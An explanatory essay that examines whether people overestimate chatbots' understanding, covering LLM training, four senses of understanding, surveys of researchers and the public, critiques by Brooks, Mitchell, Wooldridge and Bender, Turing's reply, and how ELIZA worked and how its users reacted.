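# Do people overestimate what chatbots understand? The researchers' case, the survey evidence and earlier AI hype cycles

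## What does it mean to overestimate what a chatbot understands?

A chatbot is a program that people converse with in ordinary language. Most chatbots today, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to converse, follow instructions and solve problems. Its text sounds natural, coherent and confident whether or not it is true. Many long-serving AI researchers hold that this fluency leads non-specialists to credit chatbots with understanding they lack (the "ELIZA effect"), and that the field has oversold its products in this way before.

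The claim that people overestimate what chatbots understand is hard to test as it stands, because "understanding" has several meanings and people can be wrong about a chatbot in ways that have little to do with understanding.

### How developers build a chatbot

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them in long chains of multiplication and addition. Because the network works on numbers, software first cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*).

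Developers then have the network repeatedly estimate how likely each possible token is to come next, given the start of a passage. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". As an illustration, an untrained network with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens might give each one a probability of about 0.00002. A well-trained network might give "right" 0.80, "around" 0.10 and "back" 0.05, with the remaining 0.05 spread over everything else. If the original text has "right", the training software scores each guess by the negative logarithm of the probability given to that word, which is 10.8 for the untrained network and 0.22 for the trained one. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to lower the score, and the exercise moves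 on to the next word. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes this cycle as guessing, checking and updating.

When someone uses the finished model, the weights stay fixed. The software picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The same question can therefore get different answers. In the example, about one reply in ten would read "around".

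Predicting text in this way can produce factual answers. CSET points out that the most likely continuation of "The actress that played Rose in the 1997 film Titanic is named" is the answer to a question. Learning to predict text can also give a model skills it was not specifically trained for. In 2017 OpenAI researchers trained a network only to predict the next character of product reviews, and found that part of it had become very good at telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones.

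A model at this stage is a poor assistant, and it will probably not give a useful answer if a user asks it outright for code. Developers therefore train it again on sample conversations. They also pay workers to pick the best of several replies to a prompt, then train the model to make the preferred kind of reply more probable. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this second round changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than just adding a filter. It also shapes the chatbot's manner. The first-person voice and reassuring tone come largely from what companies and raters preferred, so they are weak evidence of anything behind them.

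For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace the human judge and reward correct answers or code that passes its tests. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that wrote out steps compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and correctly chose the coffee bean. A model without such steps answered "sugar cube" and explained, line by line and just as fluently, why it fitted.

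Companies then add software that lets the model search the web, run programs and pursue a goal over many steps. Lin cites GeneGPT, a genomics system with access to scientific databases, which scored 0.83 on a test where language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. "It only predicts the next word" is therefore a poor description of the whole product, though a fair one of the model inside it.

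Keller and Eisenmann disagree with critics who sometimes conclude from this recipe alone that a word predictor cannot understand words. They argue that evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. But the recipe does not guarantee anything deep either, since training favours whatever lowers the score, which can include using surface cues. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe an early model, BERT, that came close to human scores on a test of argument comprehension. Words such as "not" were giving answers away, and when researchers changed the items to remove those cues, BERT's performance fell to roughly random guessing.

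### Four things a person can overestimate

People can overestimate how much a chatbot understands, what it can do now, how reliable a given answer is, or how quickly the technology will improve. A person can overestimate one of these and underestimate another.

A user might confide in a chatbot every evening, believe that it cares about them, and doubt that it could write working software. There is no good evidence that it cares, and the doubt about software is out of date. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can carry out loosely specified engineering work for days.

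Lin finds in user studies that some people think of a chatbot as a kind of search engine. This leads them to underestimate the program's abilities, because a search engine cannot write anything new, and to overestimate the reliability of its answers, because the sources a search engine finds at least exist. The American court case *Mata v. Avianca* exposed legal citations that an AI system had made up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that users trust wrong output because it sounds fluent and confident.

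People can also trust a chatbot too little. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had access may have rejected answers they should have accepted, though Lin emphasizes how they worked with the program. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI each made an assessment, and the AI then combined the two. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

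Beliefs about future progress are also separate from beliefs about present ability. Someone who dismisses today's chatbots as a parlour trick but expects machines to take every office job within five years underestimates what chatbots can do now and quite possibly overestimates how fast the technology will improve.

Present ability is the hardest of the four to observe directly. Observers see only performance, which is what a system did on some task, and must infer competence, the wider ability. With people, the inference usually works because skill at one thing tends to predict skill at similar things. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that it does not work for current AI, which can do well at one task and unexpectedly fail at a similar one.

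### Four senses of "understanding"

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) uses philosophy and cognitive science to sort the meanings of "understanding". Four similar senses matter here, and different evidence is relevant to each.

In the simplest sense, understanding a subject means doing its tasks well across variations. Success on unfamiliar items is better evidence of this than a high score on familiar ones. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of measurements, and EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*². On one assessment, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION, which ignores air resistance, gets 76%. But for a time missing from the table, such as 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer.

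Others use "understanding" to mean that a system has an internal model of a subject, or world model. This model represents how things in the subject are and how they change, and the system uses it to produce its answers. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) requires that such a model track real regularities, connect to its subject in a stable way and support reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding.

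Evidence for or against an internal model comes mainly from inside the network. Researchers trained one network on legal move sequences from the board game Othello and could read the state of the board from its internal activity. Another network, trained on taxi routes, predicted routes well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible streets. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot model, traced an internal step from Dallas to Texas before the answer "Austin".

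Whether this counts as understanding is partly a matter of degree. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three levels: forming a concept, keeping track of facts that link concepts, and finding a compact rule that replaces memorised facts. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who finds the Othello result compelling but concedes that no widely agreed scientific test can tell real understanding from its appearance.

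A third sense of understanding concerns whether a system's words are tied to the world as a person's are. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", which people connect with a sensation and a language model connects with other words. Understanding in this sense depends on which data the system learned from and whether it ever had contact with the things its words describe, through images, sensors or actions. Defenders reply that a model can refer to strawberries because people who knew strawberries wrote its training text. Critics require perception and action, or an intention to communicate. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* treats text-only models as completely ungrounded and models that add other kinds of input as capable of shallow understanding. Many leading models now process images and sound as well as text, so the older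 argument about text alone no longer fully covers them.

Finally, understanding can mean conscious comprehension, with some felt experience of grasping something. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother uses this sense when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that the girl does not yet know what love is. The researchers note that no measure of subjective experience is widely accepted. A chatbot's remarks about its feelings are weak evidence, since training on human writing could produce them whether or not the chatbot has any experiences.

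### Which sense the researchers mean

People who say a chatbot's understanding is overestimated usually mean humanlike understanding. In a Yale Review essay, Mitchell describes a gap between appearing to understand language and understanding it "as humans do". Mitchell and Krakauer had earlier written that human understanding involves concepts, which are internal models of things and situations that include knowledge of causes. The criticism is therefore mostly about chatbots' internal models and how their words connect to the world, with strange failures as a symptom of problems there. It could be right even if a chatbot passed very hard tests, and one silly mistake does not prove it.

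Keller and Eisenmann object that understanding is not all-or-nothing, so the fact that chatbots differ from humans does not show that they lack it. Lin grants that current models have substantial functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, but denies that they have the experiential kind that humans have.

People often switch between senses of "understand" without noticing. Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists arguing over whether an AI system understands anxiety. They talk past each other because one points to its internal features, one to its test scores, one to its history and one to whether it feels anything. Published arguments have the same problem. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a reply to critics of language models, notes that one set of critics doesn't define understanding, while another gives a precise definition, recovering a speaker's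 intent from an expression. Enthusiasts can infer from a high bar-exam score that a chatbot grasps the law, and then that it is a sympathetic adviser, while sceptics can infer from a failed puzzle that it has no internal model at all.

This matters for reading surveys. A user who says a chatbot "understood my question" may mean only that the reply was apt, and may well be right. Overattribution means crediting a system with more understanding or mind than the evidence supports. Researchers can show it only once they know which sense the person meant.

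### Who counts as an expert, and why a majority is not enough

"Expert" here means someone who researches or builds AI; psychologists, philosophers and others are identified by their field. "The public" means adults sampled without regard to expertise, in most surveys Americans. In a typical comparison, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had subjective experience was 1% among the researchers and 5% among the public.

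The difference is not necessarily the public's error. Knowing how to train a network does not make someone an authority on consciousness, and both groups in that survey also gave great weight to neuroscientists, psychologists and AI ethicists. On some questions, researchers are almost evenly divided. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". They split 51% to 49%, and since the phrase leaves the sense open, part of the disagreement may have been about what "understand" means.

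Experts have also made forecasts that failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within twenty years. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and ten years later Mitchell's essay describes a shortage of them. Expert opinion is still informative, above all about how the systems work. But a direct test of a belief should count for more than the opinion of either experts or the public. Without such a test, as with consciousness, a gap between the two groups shows only that they disagree.

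## Why do veteran AI researchers say fluent language misleads people?

Someone who talks clearly and at length about tax law can usually work out a tax bill too. People rely on links like this when they hire a plumber or interview a job candidate, and they seldom notice themselves doing it. Several researchers who have worked on AI for decades argue that the habit misleads people when the talker is a chatbot. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

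1. Among people, fluent talk about a subject usually goes with wider ability in it.
2. Observers rely on that link without noticing, even when a machine produces the talk.
3. In language models the link is weaker or absent.
4. Observers who infer understanding from a chatbot's fluency are therefore making an unreliable inference.

Few people would dispute that fluent human speakers usually understand what they are talking about, although bluffing students and confidence tricksters are exceptions. Experiments on users are needed to find out how far people assume the same of chatbots, and tests of the models are needed to find out how weak the link between fluency and understanding is in them. The conclusion is only that fluency is poor evidence of understanding in a chatbot, which leaves open whether chatbots understand anything.

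### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people who can apply a certain tax rule can also explain it fluently, and that 10% of people who cannot apply it can still explain it fluently. Before hearing a stranger speak, an observer thinks the stranger is as likely to be able to apply the rule as not.

If 100 of 200 such strangers can apply the rule, 90 of them will explain it well, and so will 10 of the 100 who cannot apply it. Of the 100 fluent explainers, 90 can apply the rule, so a fluent explanation should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to 90%.

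If the strangers were instead 200 chatbots, half of which could apply the rule, and 99% of each half explained it fluently, then 99 of the fluent chatbots could apply the rule and 99 could not. The estimate that a fluent chatbot can apply the rule should therefore stay at 50%. An observer who used the numbers for people would say 90%, which is 40 percentage points too high.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers both cases:

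odds after = odds before × (chance of fluency if able ÷ chance of fluency if unable)

The ratio in brackets is 9 for the people (0.90 ÷ 0.10) and 1 for the chatbots (0.99 ÷ 0.99), so a chatbot's fluency leaves the estimate unchanged. Real chatbots may fall in between. If chatbots that could not apply the rule explained it fluently only 66% of the time, the ratio would be 1.5 and the estimate would rise to 60%. Fluency would then be weak evidence, and an estimate of 90% would still be much too high.

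The argument removes a reason for believing that a chatbot understands, but it does not prove that understanding is absent. Someone whose estimate was 50% before reading a fluent explanation should stay at 50%. Someone who began at 80%, perhaps because the chatbot had handled similar rules correctly, should likewise stay at 80%.

To learn more, the observer needs evidence that separates able chatbots from the others, which a set of unfamiliar tax cases might provide. If 90% of able chatbots would solve the set and only 5% of the others would, success is 18 times as likely from an able chatbot, and it raises the observer's estimate that the chatbot is able from 50% to about 95%.

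### Rodney Brooks on performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who began graduate work in AI in 1976 and later directed MIT's AI laboratory, has made this argument for more than a decade. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, a 2025 blog post, he presents as his "first law" of AI that when people see an AI system do one task, they immediately estimate how good it must be at related ones, and the estimate is usually "wildly overinflated". Brooks calls the effect of a chatbot's language "the classic con", in which a fast talker seems to have more to offer than he does. Most people who speak well can also reason and tell true statements from false ones, so listeners assume that a language model can too, and conclude that it could do any office job.

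Brooks (2015) made his version of the argument before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* used chess as an example. Programs on ordinary laptops could beat every human player, but they could not explain why a move was good, except that it left the opponent with worse options. A student could practise against one but had to work out the lessons alone. Brooks also described a network that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who could write that label would know roughly where the baby's feet should be in relation to its eyes, and would not mistake a collage of body parts for a baby. The network lacked that knowledge, and its label would not help a robot pick the baby up.

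Brooks applied the same reasoning to ChatGPT when it made the subject popular. In a 2023 interview with IEEE Spectrum, quoted by Futurism, he said that people's methods of "generalizing from a performance to a competence" do not work on AI systems. People learned these methods by judging other people, and Brooks (2025), reviewing his own predictions, notes that they do not work well on other species either.

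Brooks adds that people who do not know how a technology works cannot tell where its limits are. He points out that Isaac Newton spent half his working life on alchemy because nobody at the time knew that chemistry cannot alter the nucleus of an atom. Similarly, a user who does not know how a chatbot produces its replies may take an impressive reply as a sign that the chatbot has no limits.

In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), Brooks describes getting a fluent wrong answer himself. He was moving old software to a new kind of Apple computer and asked ChatGPT how to get round a problem with memory. The reply ran to several paragraphs and mentioned the new computer by name, but its instructions, though correct for the older model, were completely wrong for the new one. A human expert who could explain the old method so well would probably have known that it no longer applied.

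Brooks often claims more than this argument supports. In the 2023 post he wrote that GPT models cannot reason and have no model of the world, and in 2025 he wrote that language models can only predict likely next words. These claims about what happens inside the systems do not follow from observers being bad judges, and how the systems were trained is not enough on its own to establish them.

Later results have also weakened the flat claim that language models cannot reason. One of the 2023 examples was a ChatGPT reply suggesting that a smaller car might help someone whose table did not fit in the car. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the mathematician Steven Strogatz recounts that by July 2026 an AI model had solved the unit distance problem, an old question posed by Paul Erdős. The model joined two parts of mathematics in a way that people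 had hardly tried. Melanie Mitchell, whom Strogatz was interviewing, called this kind of combination creative. Nobody had published the solution, so the model could not simply have repeated it.

Brooks's point about extrapolation still holds. A solution to an open problem is far better evidence of mathematical ability than a fluent paragraph, but it is little evidence of whether the same model will notice that a user's computer is a different type from the one in the instructions. Brooks (2026) himself reports "real progress" in programs that help people write code in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, though he calls this a narrow field.

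### Michael Wooldridge on the AI people expected

Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford professor who has worked on AI for more than 30 years, gave the Royal Society's Michael Faraday Prize Lecture in February 2026. The advance summary, *This is not the AI we were promised* (2026), describes chatbots as seeming to be "confident, articulate experts" on anything while failing many basic tests of rational intelligence. According to the summary, they cannot tell what is true, contradict themselves, cannot recognise the limits of their knowledge and are "comically suggestible", whereas most people had expected AI to be "remorselessly logical".

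In his lecture, Michael Wooldridge contrasted language models with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", according to Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026). A computer with this kind of intelligence calculates a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem, as a pocket calculator does. Language models work mainly by matching patterns across enormous amounts of data.

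The contrast suggests another reason why people may trust chatbots too much. People have learned from calculators and spreadsheets that a computer's answer is normally right, and from conversation that a fluent speaker normally knows the subject. A chatbot is a computer program that speaks fluently, so both lessons seem to apply to it. This mistake is mostly about how reliable an answer is, so a user could make it without believing that the program understands anything.

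Wooldridge stressed that the lecture was not a critique of AI, and he called the systems "quite marvellously weird". His list of failings needs some care as evidence, because people are also inconsistent and suggestible, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing. The contrast with algorithms also fits the language model better than the finished chatbot. A chatbot that writes and runs a short program to add up a column of figures gives its user a calculated answer, provided the program is right.

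### Melanie Mitchell on tests made for people

Mitchell argues that a chatbot's exam results can mislead people in the same way as its fluent language. A bar exam has a limited number of questions, and examiners infer from the answers that a candidate can handle many other legal problems. In her essay for The Yale Review, she points out that this inference rests on hidden assumptions, including that no candidate has memorised large parts of the internet. That is safe to assume about law graduates but not about language models, so a score that predicts how well a person will do may not do so for a model.

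In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell also calls it "almost like a fallacy" to think that a system which can do a set of tasks can therefore do the job of a person who does them. Lawyers, for example, do much more than answer well-defined questions one after another.

The interview also includes the story of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The horse would answer 14 plus 12 by tapping a hoof 26 times, which convinced many scientists. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer. It had been reacting to slight, unconscious changes in the questioner's face as the taps reached the right number.

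Researchers can run the same kind of check on a machine. Mitchell describes an AI system that scored well on questions about diagrams in scientific papers. It could still answer the questions when researchers withheld the diagrams, because something in the wording was correlated with the right answers. Its high score therefore did not show that it could read diagrams.

People can also underestimate AI systems. Mitchell explains that psychologists distinguish performance without competence, as when a student has memorised one solution but cannot solve a slightly different problem, from competence without performance, as when a student knows the method but freezes in the exam. A chatbot that stumbles over an oddly worded question might be an example of either. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) asks researchers to borrow methods from the study of animal minds and to design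 experiments that neither overstate nor understate what AI systems can do. Brooks's first law covers only overestimates, but deciding that a chatbot is useless at everything because it miscounted the letters in a word is the same kind of unsafe generalisation.

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), published before ChatGPT appeared, Mitchell listed four fallacies that she thought lay behind overconfident predictions about AI:

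- People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence.
- They assume that things people find easy will be easy for machines, and that things people find hard will be hard for machines.
- They are swayed by names that researchers have borrowed from human psychology.
- They suppose that intelligence belongs entirely to the brain and does not depend on having a body.

The list is mainly about how fast AI will progress, and it explains mistaken forecasts better than mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot understands now. The complaint about narrow tasks is also weaker today, because one language model can translate, answer legal questions and write software. Mitchell told Strogatz that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far.

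### How names can mislead

The fallacy about borrowed names comes from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who mocked his own field in a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. McDermott complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", then assumed the parts did what the names suggested. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and suggested replacing them with meaningless ones, such as "G0034", to see whether anyone still believed that the program understood something.

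His remedy also applies to current terms. Companies sell "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before answering. If companies called them "G0034 models" instead, buyers would have to ask what the extra steps achieve. The coffee bean riddle showed that they do achieve something. Renaming the models wouldn't change those results, but it would remove any support the name alone gives to the idea that the models reason.

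Mitchell and Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, extend the complaint to the field's name. In her Yale Review essay, Mitchell says "artificial intelligence" could be called AI's "original sin". Two of the field's founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing", which does not bring a person to mind. Mitchell thinks the choice of name matters because people now use chatbots as companions, therapists and even romantic partners, and nobody would look for a romantic partner in something they thought of as a library.

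Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the start. John McCarthy and the other organisers of a 1956 summer project needed a label that would tie together their varied research problems, appeal to a funder and set their work apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics. The same label now covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs of faces and produce text. Bender thinks that using one name for these separate systems, built for separate purposes, creates the illusion of a single thing that can learn anything.

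That objection is fair for the field as a whole, but less so for language models, because a single model can do many of the language tasks that once needed separate programs. A person who sees one chatbot translate a letter and then correct a spreadsheet formula is right to think it has a wide range of abilities.

### How much of the meaning comes from the reader

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues had earlier made a different case in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which is mostly about the costs and biases of building ever larger language models. Its title comes from a passage that describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how often they go together in its training text, without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in choosing the words.

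Bender and her colleagues argued that readers supply much of the sense they find in the machine's output. Listeners work out what a speaker means by keeping track of what the speaker knows, believes and is trying to achieve. Readers do this automatically with text too, even when no one meant anything by the words, and then credit the machine with the coherence.

Brooks and Bender therefore disagree about where the error begins. Brooks thinks observers generalise too far from a real achievement. Bender doubts that observers, including researchers, have described the achievement correctly. In her 2026 article, she suggests that when people who test language models report "reasoning", they may be reading it into a system that only models which word forms tend to follow which. She argues that test scores cannot support a claim about general abilities without an explanation of why the system does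 well.

Readers probably do supply much of the meaning in some conversations. Someone who receives a vague, sympathetic reply about a bereavement can find more insight in it than the words contain. But whether a program sorts a list correctly, or a mathematical proof passes a computer check, doesn't depend on how anyone reads it. Successes like these are evidence of understanding in the sense of doing a task well. They do not show that the model meant anything by its words, which is the sense Bender and her colleagues mostly had in mind.

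In 2022 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads the joke as an attempt to weaken a description that undermined OpenAI's claims about its product. Still, if the only evidence that a chatbot understands is its behaviour, it is fair to ask what better evidence people have about one another.

### Turing's reply

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that the question "Can machines think?" was too unclear to answer and proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to work out which one is pretending to be something it isn't. The pretender can be a computer. Some critics said that a machine could never really think or feel, however well it played. Turing answered that nobody can check this directly in another person either. People politely assume that everyone thinks,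 and he saw no good reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

His answer is strong against the claim that no behaviour could ever count as evidence of understanding, but weaker against the argument about fluency. In the tax example, the observer applies the same formula to people and chatbots and judges both by behaviour alone. The fluent explanation counts for less from a chatbot because it does not distinguish chatbots that can apply the rule from those that cannot. People can also judge one another on more than a single conversation, because they have similar bodies and upbringings and long experience of how talk and ability go together.

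Turing did not think fluent conversation was enough either. He compared his game to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions to check whether a student understands a subject or has only learned it "parrot fashion". Bender objects that a player only needs to simulate a conversation, and that ELIZA, a simple chatbot, had shown by 1966 how little this could require. How much the game can reveal therefore depends heavily on the questions. An hour of unfamiliar problems provides much better evidence of understanding than a friendly chat, which provides little.

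### How many researchers agree

A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, gives some idea of how common the veterans' view is. In March 2025 an AAAI panel published a report on the future of AI research. Its chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which Brooks chaired, argues that most people first encountered AI during the present boom and have no way to judge the claims they hear. It suggests that part of the problem is that people use "AI" as if it were one thing. It uses a comparison by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If English had only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, rockets and nuclear submarines, almost anything people said about vehicles would be wrong for most of them.

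The panel surveyed 475 researchers and let them choose which themes to answer questions about. About 171 of them (36%) chose this one. The main question was whether they agreed that "The current perception of AI capabilities matches the reality of AI research and development." Of those who answered, 47% disagreed and 32% strongly disagreed, for a total of 79%.

The 79% comes to about 135 people, or 28% of everyone surveyed. The survey therefore does not show that four in five AI researchers think the public overestimates AI, though news reports could easily present it that way. People may have chosen the theme because hype already annoyed them, and the chapter warns readers to keep this bias in mind.

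The statement's wording is also ambiguous. It does not specify whose perception it means, so respondents could have been thinking of investors, journalists or the general public. It also gives no direction, so a researcher who thought that people *underestimate* AI would have disagreed with it too. The chapter concludes that respondents thought perceptions of AI were "overblown". Most of them probably did mean that, given that other questions referred to "the hype", but the 79% figure alone does not measure that opinion.

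The next question, "In what way is the mismatch hindering AI research?", was worded as if there were a mismatch and it did harm. Ninety percent chose some kind of harm, most often that hype was driving the direction of research (74%). This is more than the 79% who had said there was a mismatch, which suggests that the wording influenced some answers.

The survey also found that 78% of respondents thought researchers should organise an effort to check the truth of claims about AI, and 87% supported an initiative to teach the public, including journalists and investors, about the variety of AI techniques. These results are good evidence that a sizeable group of researchers was worried about hype in early 2025. They cannot show how common the worry was across the field, or whether the public held the mistaken beliefs that worried these researchers.

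### Are the veterans defending their own methods?

Critics can argue that the veterans have a motive for their doubts, since people who spent their careers on other approaches to AI have reason to play down the one that overtook them. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, described something like this in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. When programs that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, he wrote, researchers who had tried to build human chess knowledge into their programs took it badly and objected that people didn't play that way. Brooks's 2015 remarks about chess sound rather similar.

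In his 2023 post, Brooks listed some thirty AI techniques and systems that people had hailed as the arrival of human-level intelligence. He then wondered whether he was "just a grumpy old guy" who expected the same disappointment again out of habit, and he did not rule it out. In his 2015 essay, he acknowledged that many researchers had once been sure that backpropagation, the method that now trains language models, had no future. He predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, but he admits that he had no idea it would be language models.

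However, the researchers' careers do not explain the disagreement very well. Mitchell's Yale Review essay describes a split among the people who built the winning methods. Geoffrey Hinton expects AI systems to become much more intelligent than people, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that a network must learn about the world to predict text well. Yann LeCun won a Turing Award for work on neural networks, so he was hardly defending an older rival to them when he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

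In his post on humanoid robots, Brooks notes that many academics, investors and company founders have staked papers, money or years of work on the idea that language models can reason. Brooks also has an interest, since he has founded robotics companies that compete with others for attention and investment.

Interests like these are a reason to be careful with claims that rest mostly on an expert's judgement, such as a forecast that humanoid robots are decades away or an assurance that a language model understands the world. They matter much less to the argument about fluency, because anyone can check its premises. For example, the argument would fail if chatbots that cannot apply a tax rule explained it much less fluently than chatbots that can.

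## What do people attribute to a chatbot when they talk to it?

The argument about fluency assumes that people judge chatbots by habits they formed with other people. The oldest evidence for this is mostly anecdotes about ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s. Controlled experiments with ChatGPT and similar chatbots have since produced more mixed results, partly because they measure different beliefs.

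### How ELIZA produced its replies

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that follows a script, a separate list of keywords and rules that people could edit. The program had no neural network and learned nothing from examples. DOCTOR, the script that became famous, made it respond roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would. These therapists mostly reflect a patient's remarks back instead of giving advice.

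Weizenbaum explained the method with the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program dealt with such a sentence in three steps:

1. It looked up each word, from left to right, in the script's list of keywords. Here it would find "you".
2. It tried the decomposition rules listed under that keyword until one fitted. The rule (0 YOU 0 ME) fits any sentence that contains "you" and ends in "me", because each 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts this sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
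3. It applied a reassembly rule that belonged to that decomposition rule. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) puts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase, and the program prints "What makes you think I hate you".

No step depends on what "hate" means. If the user had typed a made-up verb such as "florp", the same rules would have produced "What makes you think I florp you". Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner with a good ear who catches only a couple of words but wants to seem interested.

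A few refinements made the replies look more attentive. Keywords had ranks, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" the program could pass over "I" and respond to "everybody" by asking who in particular the user was thinking of. When a sentence contained no keyword, the program printed a remark such as "Please go on" or brought back something it had stored earlier. In the conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. She had mentioned the boyfriend near the start, and the program had saved that sentence because it contained "my". It used the sentence again because it found no keyword in "Bullies", but the question looks like an insight into her relationships.

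Weizenbaum pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that every reply in the conversation except that last question responded only to the line just before it. The reader imagined any other continuity.

Giving the program the role of a psychotherapist also hid its ignorance. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption and also credits the listener with background knowledge and reasoning. Bender and her colleagues made much the same point 55 years later about people reading the output of language models.

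### What Weizenbaum reported about users

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He did not say how many. The following year he added the story the program is now best known for. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for a long time and knew it was a machine. She asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought this showed how well the program maintained "the illusion of understanding".

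By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum was much more worried. *Weizenbaum's secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes a passage in which he recalled being startled by how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program. He wrote that he had not realised that very short exposures to a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

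*Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide about his book, lists three reactions to ELIZA that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with the program, therapists suggested automated therapy, and people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of making computers understand language. Berry and Ciston quote an interview in which Weizenbaum remembered psychiatrists near MIT who were "instant converts" and kept urging him to develop the program for clinical use.

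Weizenbaum's conclusion was largely moral. According to the University of St Andrews slide *Computer Power and Human Reason*, his book attacks the use of AI programs in some situations, not the possibility of AI. Better programs would not remove that objection.

Later writers named the reaction the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described it in 1995 as people's tendency to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols from a computer. By that definition the effect is always a mistake, so identifying a case of it requires knowing how much understanding is warranted. This is easy for ELIZA, because anyone can read the script and see how little understanding is involved, but researchers disagree about how much to attribute to current models.

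### How thin the ELIZA evidence is

The secretary may have felt that the program understood her, or she may have been about to type something personal that she didn't want her employer to read. Weizenbaum did not report asking her.

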